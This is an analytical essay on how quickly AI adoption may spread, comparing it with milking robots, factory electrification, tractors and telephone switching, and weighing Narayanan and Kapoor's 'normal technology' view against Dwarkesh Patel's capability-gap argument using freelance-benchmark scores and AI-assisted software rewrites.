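If they all used AI only at home, the savings would be zero, but the number of weekly users would not change.

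## Arguments from past technologies to AI

More than a billion people use AI, but American workers estimate that it saves them only about 2 percent of their working hours. Some researchers expect that gap to last for decades, as similar gaps did with electricity. Others think software will spread much faster than machines did. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that most of the gap exists because AI still can't do most of the work, not because adoption is slow.

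### The case for decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor class AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy "on the timescale of decades". Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* divides the process into four stages: better models, products based on them, people learning to use the products, and changes to organisations and laws. Each stage has its own speed limit. The last is the hardest to predict because many people have to act together. Their example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious.

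The need for safety slows the spread of AI further. Prospect magazine describes two of their examples. Hospitals have tried AI that predicts conditions such as sepsis, but it often failed in real use. Self-driving cars took much longer than expected because they have to cope with rare events, such as a box falling off the lorry in front.

None of this assumes that AI will stop improving. After a disappointing model release in 2025, some readers came round to Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The two replied that these readers had misunderstood it, and that neither the release nor a breakthrough the next day should change anyone's mind. Even an AI that improved itself would face limits outside its own design. The trading firm Citadel Securities made the same point in February 2026 under the heading "Recursive Technology ≠ Recursive Adoption", quoted in Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology,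 non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026). But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that jobs will change more than they disappear, and that people will spend more and more of their time controlling AI. A farmer with a milking robot already works a little like this, checking lists of cows instead of attaching milking cups. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, accepts that AI will spread slowly where safety is critical but disputes that it will remain a tool.

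### The case for a fast spread

A chatbot is free to try and runs on a computer or phone that the user already owns. It can also help install itself, for example by writing the code that connects it to a firm's older systems. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, years faster than Instagram or Netflix.

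Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but those people still have to learn what to do with it. They also object to comparing ChatGPT's early growth with that of social networks and Netflix. Social networks grow slowly at first because they are useless until one's friends join, and Netflix started with few films and required a subscription. They add that ChatGPT took another year to go from 100 to 200 million users. This last point is much weaker now, since OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026.

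Another of their examples partly undercuts their argument. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used one on a given day. Then OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, and use rose sharply. That one change removed the obstacle for every user at once, without their having to learn anything. No robot maker could do the same for farmers with tie-stall barns.

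### Patel's objection

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calls talk of diffusion lags "cope" for missing capabilities. He borrows an argument from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes that skilled immigrants find work in a new economy almost immediately, so an AI with the same abilities would too. Patel adds that the AI should be easier to hire than a person because it could read all of a company's files in minutes. An employer who had tested one copy would also know what the next copy could do, but can't be as sure about a new employee.

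Patel thinks AI lacks the ability to learn on the job. He describes a biologist deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that it was easy to train AI to do this. Patel replies that nobody will build a training programme for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and another for each small task like it. A person learns hundreds of such tasks from experience and a few corrections.

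The comparison between AI and immigrants is stronger than it looks. American dairies rely heavily on immigrants, and farmers didn't have to rebuild their milking parlours for them, because parlours were already designed for people. A robot that could attach the cups just as well needed a different barn. An AI that could use office software as a person does could work in most offices without changes to them. But some jobs also require a licence. A foreign surgeon may need years to get one, however well she operates, and an AI surgeon would face at least the same rules.

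### Freelance projects as a test

If Patel is right, AI should spread quickly once it can do a whole job. The best available measure of that ability is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI created. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects, such as animations, floor plans and data analyses, most of which freelancers had already completed for pay. The projects had taken people a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633. Each AI agent got the client's brief and files. Three people then judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's.

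In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects and earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 percent. The judges found poor quality in 46 percent of the agents' work, missing parts in 36 percent and corrupted files in 18 percent. In one typical failure, an agent delivered a video of 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes.

By July 2026 the best score was 16.1 percent, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Part of the gain came from the set-up: a second agent now played a demanding client and sent bad work back, and the top model, Claude Fable 5, could spend up to $150 on a project. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

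These scores also allow a rough adoption threshold. Suppose that a client tries AI first and hires a freelancer only if the result is unusable. Trying AI pays when

success rate × freelancer's price > cost of the attempt

If an attempt costs the full $150 allowed in July, the success rate has to exceed

$150 ÷ $633 = 24% for a project at the average price

$150 ÷ $200 = 75% for a project at the median price

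At a success rate of 2.5 or 16.1 percent, a client would have lost money on both. At 41.3 percent, the client gains on the first and still loses on the second. The calculation overstates AI's value by leaving out the time spent checking, but it also understates it because many attempts probably cost less than $150. It also assumes that AI succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive projects. That may be roughly right by now, because 新智元 reports that on this index, unlike in programming, projects that take people longer weren't reliably harder for AI.

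So Patel was right about 2025, at least for this kind of work. The software failed 39 times out of 40, which is enough to explain why clients didn't hand it whole projects, even if there was no adoption lag. By the threshold above, AI became worth trying on an average project only between July and November 2026, and it is too early to say how quickly clients will respond.

Other tests also show that models lack some abilities. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave leading models tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and that the best two scored 65 percent on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that no model met Epoch AI's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of general capability. The Remote Labor Index omits work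 that requires teamwork or talking to a client, so even a perfect score wouldn't mean that AI could replace the average office worker.

Patel also proposed revenue as a measure. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he thought employers would spend trillions on AI that could do the same work. He expected AI models to earn hundreds of billions by 2030. According to Fortune, Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier. Over roughly the same period, the share of American firms using AI grew by less than half. Most of the extra money probably came from customers who began using AI much more heavily or switched from a competitor. Such a fast rise in spending as AI became more capable fits Patel's view better than Narayanan and Kapoor's.

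But AI's missing abilities can't fully explain why some workers don't use it. Bick and colleagues found that people doing the same task in the same job often differ in whether they use AI, and Danish workers used chatbots far more where employers encouraged it, even though the same software was available to all of these workers.

Milking robots also had both problems, one after the other. Until about 2005 they were unreliable, and Patel's explanation would have been largely correct. After that they worked, but they took another 17 years to reach a third of Dutch dairy farms.

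### Milking robots and AI, factor by factor

| Factor | Milking robots | AI | Likely effect on AI's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-front capital | About $200,000 per box, often plus a building | Little or nothing for a chatbot, more for a custom system | Shorter |
| Smallest purchase | A box for about 60 cows | A single user | Shorter |
| Replacement cycle | About 20 years | A month for a subscription, decades for some core software | Shorter for most uses |
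| Rebuilding | Often a new barn | No construction, but often new ways of working | Shorter for first use, unclear for substitution |
| Cost of error | Lost milk, an infected udder | From an awkward sentence to a wrong diagnosis | Depends on the job |
| Labour saved | About 15% of a farm's labour | About 6% of a user's hours | Longer |
| Speed of improvement | New models every few years, at similar prices | From 2.5% to 41.3% of freelance projects in 13 months | Unclear |
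| New firms | Rare, since they need land, cows and often quota | Easy in software, hard in medicine or banking | Shorter where entry is open |

Most of the factors favour a shorter lag for AI, but one serious obstacle can outweigh several advantages, as tie-stall barns did for milking robots in Quebec.

The labour saved is a good example. A firm can buy AI for one person at a time, but it can't lay off 6 percent of an employee. To save one full-time position at that rate, it needs

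1 ÷ 0.056 = about 18 users

whose work is similar enough to share out among the other 17. A small firm with one bookkeeper, one designer and one lawyer can't do this. Farmers have to buy robots in large steps, and employers have to cut jobs in large steps. That may be one reason why AI use has grown so much faster than substitution.

The consequences of error seem to affect adoption within jobs as well as between them. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which most American doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent used it for help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. An exposure study would count both tasks as exposed to AI, but doctors adopted it for transcription, where mistakes are easy to spot and correct.

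Fast improvement gives employers more reason to adopt AI and also more reason to wait. An employer who can cancel a subscription next month gains almost nothing by waiting. A company that would spend a year building its own system around one model has more reason to wait, because the next model may do the job without that work. A farmer deciding whether to buy this year's milking robot faced a similar choice, but could be fairly sure that next year's wouldn't be several times better.

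New firms could matter more to the spread of AI than any change in old ones. Economists call it "Schumpeterian displacement", after Joseph Schumpeter, when newcomers take business from established firms instead of prompting them to change. A new design agency can start with AI and two employees, and has no old routines to give up. The share of agencies using AI then rises as older ones close, much as the share of Danish herds milked by robots rose when other farms gave up dairy farming. Displacement was slow in dairy farming because few new farms opened. It could be much quicker in online services than in hospitals, where newcomers need the same licences as established ones.

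### Rewriting software in days

For many companies, the closest equivalent to a tie-stall barn is old software. It works and other systems depend on it, so replacing it used to cost more than it was worth. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that in 2000 the programmer Joel Spolsky called a rewrite from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company could make. The article also lists companies that have recently rewritten large programs or begun to, including Shopify, X and Discord.

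The best-documented case is Bun, a tool for running JavaScript. It had 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig, and its users kept running into crashes and memory leaks. The language Rust prevents many such errors automatically. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner had AI translate the program into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others checked it for mistakes without seeing the first one's reasoning.

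The AI would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that the same work would have taken three engineers who knew the program a year, so the AI would have cost about $55,000 per engineer-year. The engineers would also have had to stop fixing bugs and adding features during that time, and Sumner writes, "We never would've done that".

GitHub's case was slower and closer to ordinary practice. The company rewrote the software that runs its Copilot coding agent in more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, also says that nobody could have afforded this before AI agents. The rewrite took more than one person's time, although the headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 worth of AI, as Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime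 to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 sets of changes, with human review, while GitHub kept releasing new versions.

These rewrites are evidence against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Old code is a barrier to adoption that lies outside the AI model, and better models made it much cheaper to replace. If AI can do the same for a payroll system or a hospital's records software, one of the main reasons for a long replacement cycle will weaken.

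Bun had an unusual advantage, however. Its test suite makes more than a million checks and is written in a different language from either version, so the same tests could be run on both. Willison (2026) also emphasises this. Even so, the rewrite introduced 19 known errors, which the team has since fixed. Many older business systems have few tests, and other programs may rely on their undocumented quirks. tianpan.co (2026) argues that the question is now how cheaply a company can check that a new system behaves like the old one, rather than whether it can afford the rewrite. Checking is easiest for internal tools, where the company controls every program that depends on them.

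The two best-known examples also come from companies that sell AI for programming. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and used an Anthropic model that had not yet been released. Both companies had expert staff and a reason to publish a success, and firms whose rewrites failed have less reason to write about them.

More importantly, nobody who used these programs had to work differently. Sumner reports that when Anthropic moved its own coding tool to the new Bun, the tool started 10 percent faster on Linux and "barely anyone noticed". A farmer who switches to robots, by contrast, has to reorganise the farm. The rewrites show that AI can cut the cost of replacing equipment, but not that it can cut the cost of reorganising how people work.

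### Is milking a fair case?

Anyone who wants to argue that AI will spread slowly can find a slow technology to compare it with. Milking robots could be an example picked this way, so it helps to look at other machines that replaced human or animal labour.

| Technology | First practical use | Wide use | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milking machines, United States | Early 1900s | About half of cows, 1950 | About 45 |
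| Tractors, United States | About 1910 | Had largely replaced horses, 1960 | About 50 |
| Electric power in American factories | Early 1880s | About half of mechanical power, around 1920 | About 40 |
| Automatic telephone switching, United States | 1892 | More than half of the network, 1940 | Almost 50 |
| Milking robots, Netherlands | 1992 | A third of farms, 2022 | 30 |

Milking robots didn't spread unusually slowly by this standard. The lags are all between 30 and 50 years, although the dates are rough and the shares differ.

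Hand-attached milking machines spread quickly in the 1940s, but they had already been on sale for decades. Only about one American farm in ten had electricity in the mid-1930s, and most had it by 1950, which probably explains much of the delay and the sudden rise. A forecaster would therefore get a lag of ten years when counting from 1940, but about 45 years when counting from the first machines.

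Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to compare AI with the electrification of factories. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), Paul David explains that many factory owners had steam engines that drove all their machines through shafts and belts, and that it didn't pay to scrap a plant that still worked. The largest gains came when owners built new single-storey factories with a motor for each machine. Fast-growing industries electrified first because they were building new plants anyway. Dutch farmers with a working milking parlour similarly judged that it didn't pay to replace it with robots.

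The American telephone company AT&T was slow to replace its operators with automatic switching, even though it had plenty of money and engineers and only one narrow task to automate. An inventor opened an automatic exchange in 1892, but AT&T didn't begin replacing its operators until 1919 and closed its last manual exchange in 1978. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, trace the delay to the many other parts of the business that depended on how operators worked. Automatic switching also paid only in large cities at first, just as milking robots pay only in herds of a certain size. *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), by the same researchers, found that young women as a group found other work, but that existing operators were more likely to end up in lower-paid jobs or out of work.

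The history of the tractor supports Patel's argument. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri (2014) show that the tractor's slow spread can be explained without assuming that farmers were reluctant or faced obstacles to adoption. Early tractors were poor and farm wages were low, so horses remained the better choice on many farms. Adoption rose as tractors improved and wages increased.

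All five cases involve heavy equipment, so they can't show how fast software spreads. Arnon's list of digital technologies gives a much shorter lag, but it measures use, while the table above mostly measures work taken over. David chose electricity because he wanted a slow case that could help explain why computers hadn't yet raised productivity. Researchers have less reason to write about a technology that spread as quickly as expected.

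Arnon's list is the better guide to people's first use of AI, and AI is already ahead of it. AT&T is probably a closer comparison than milking for the replacement of jobs in large organisations, because its problem was the connections between one task and everything around it. Milking robots are most useful for understanding why similar small businesses with access to the same machine decide differently, which neither of the other cases explains well.

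### Observations that would favour each view

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow however good it becomes, so test scores can't refute their view. It could be refuted if AI came to do a task as well as people and more cheaply, and the hours that people are paid to do that task then fell rapidly. They are turning their project for testing AI agents into a warning system for such cases, which they write would "much more acutely stress our theses".

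Freelance projects are a good test of Patel's view because clients have no staff to dismiss or building to convert, and they make a new choice with every project. If AI reaches 90 percent on the Remote Labor Index and clients still pay people for most such projects five years later, Patel's view will be hard to defend. Slow adoption by these clients would also suggest even slower adoption elsewhere. Fast adoption would support Patel and the people who expect AI to spread rapidly, but it would be weak evidence about hospitals or courts.

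Patel's view also implies that differences between similar users should be small and brief. If two accounting firms have the same software and similar clients, but after several years one still uses AI for ten times as much of its work, habits and organisation must be holding the other back. Quick adoption by firms with old systems and many employees would be the strongest evidence for a fast spread, since start-ups and programmers were always likely to adopt AI early.

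It will take years to tell whether the share of working hours that AI saves is growing by a constant amount or a constant proportion. The share rose from 1.6 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. If it keeps gaining the same number of percentage points each year, it will reach 10 percent around 2049. If it keeps growing by about 20 percent a year, it will reach 10 percent around 2034. By mid-2028, the share would be 2.9 percent in the first case and 3.2 percent in the second, too close for a survey of workers' own estimates to distinguish. If the share doubled every year instead, it would be almost 9 percent by then.
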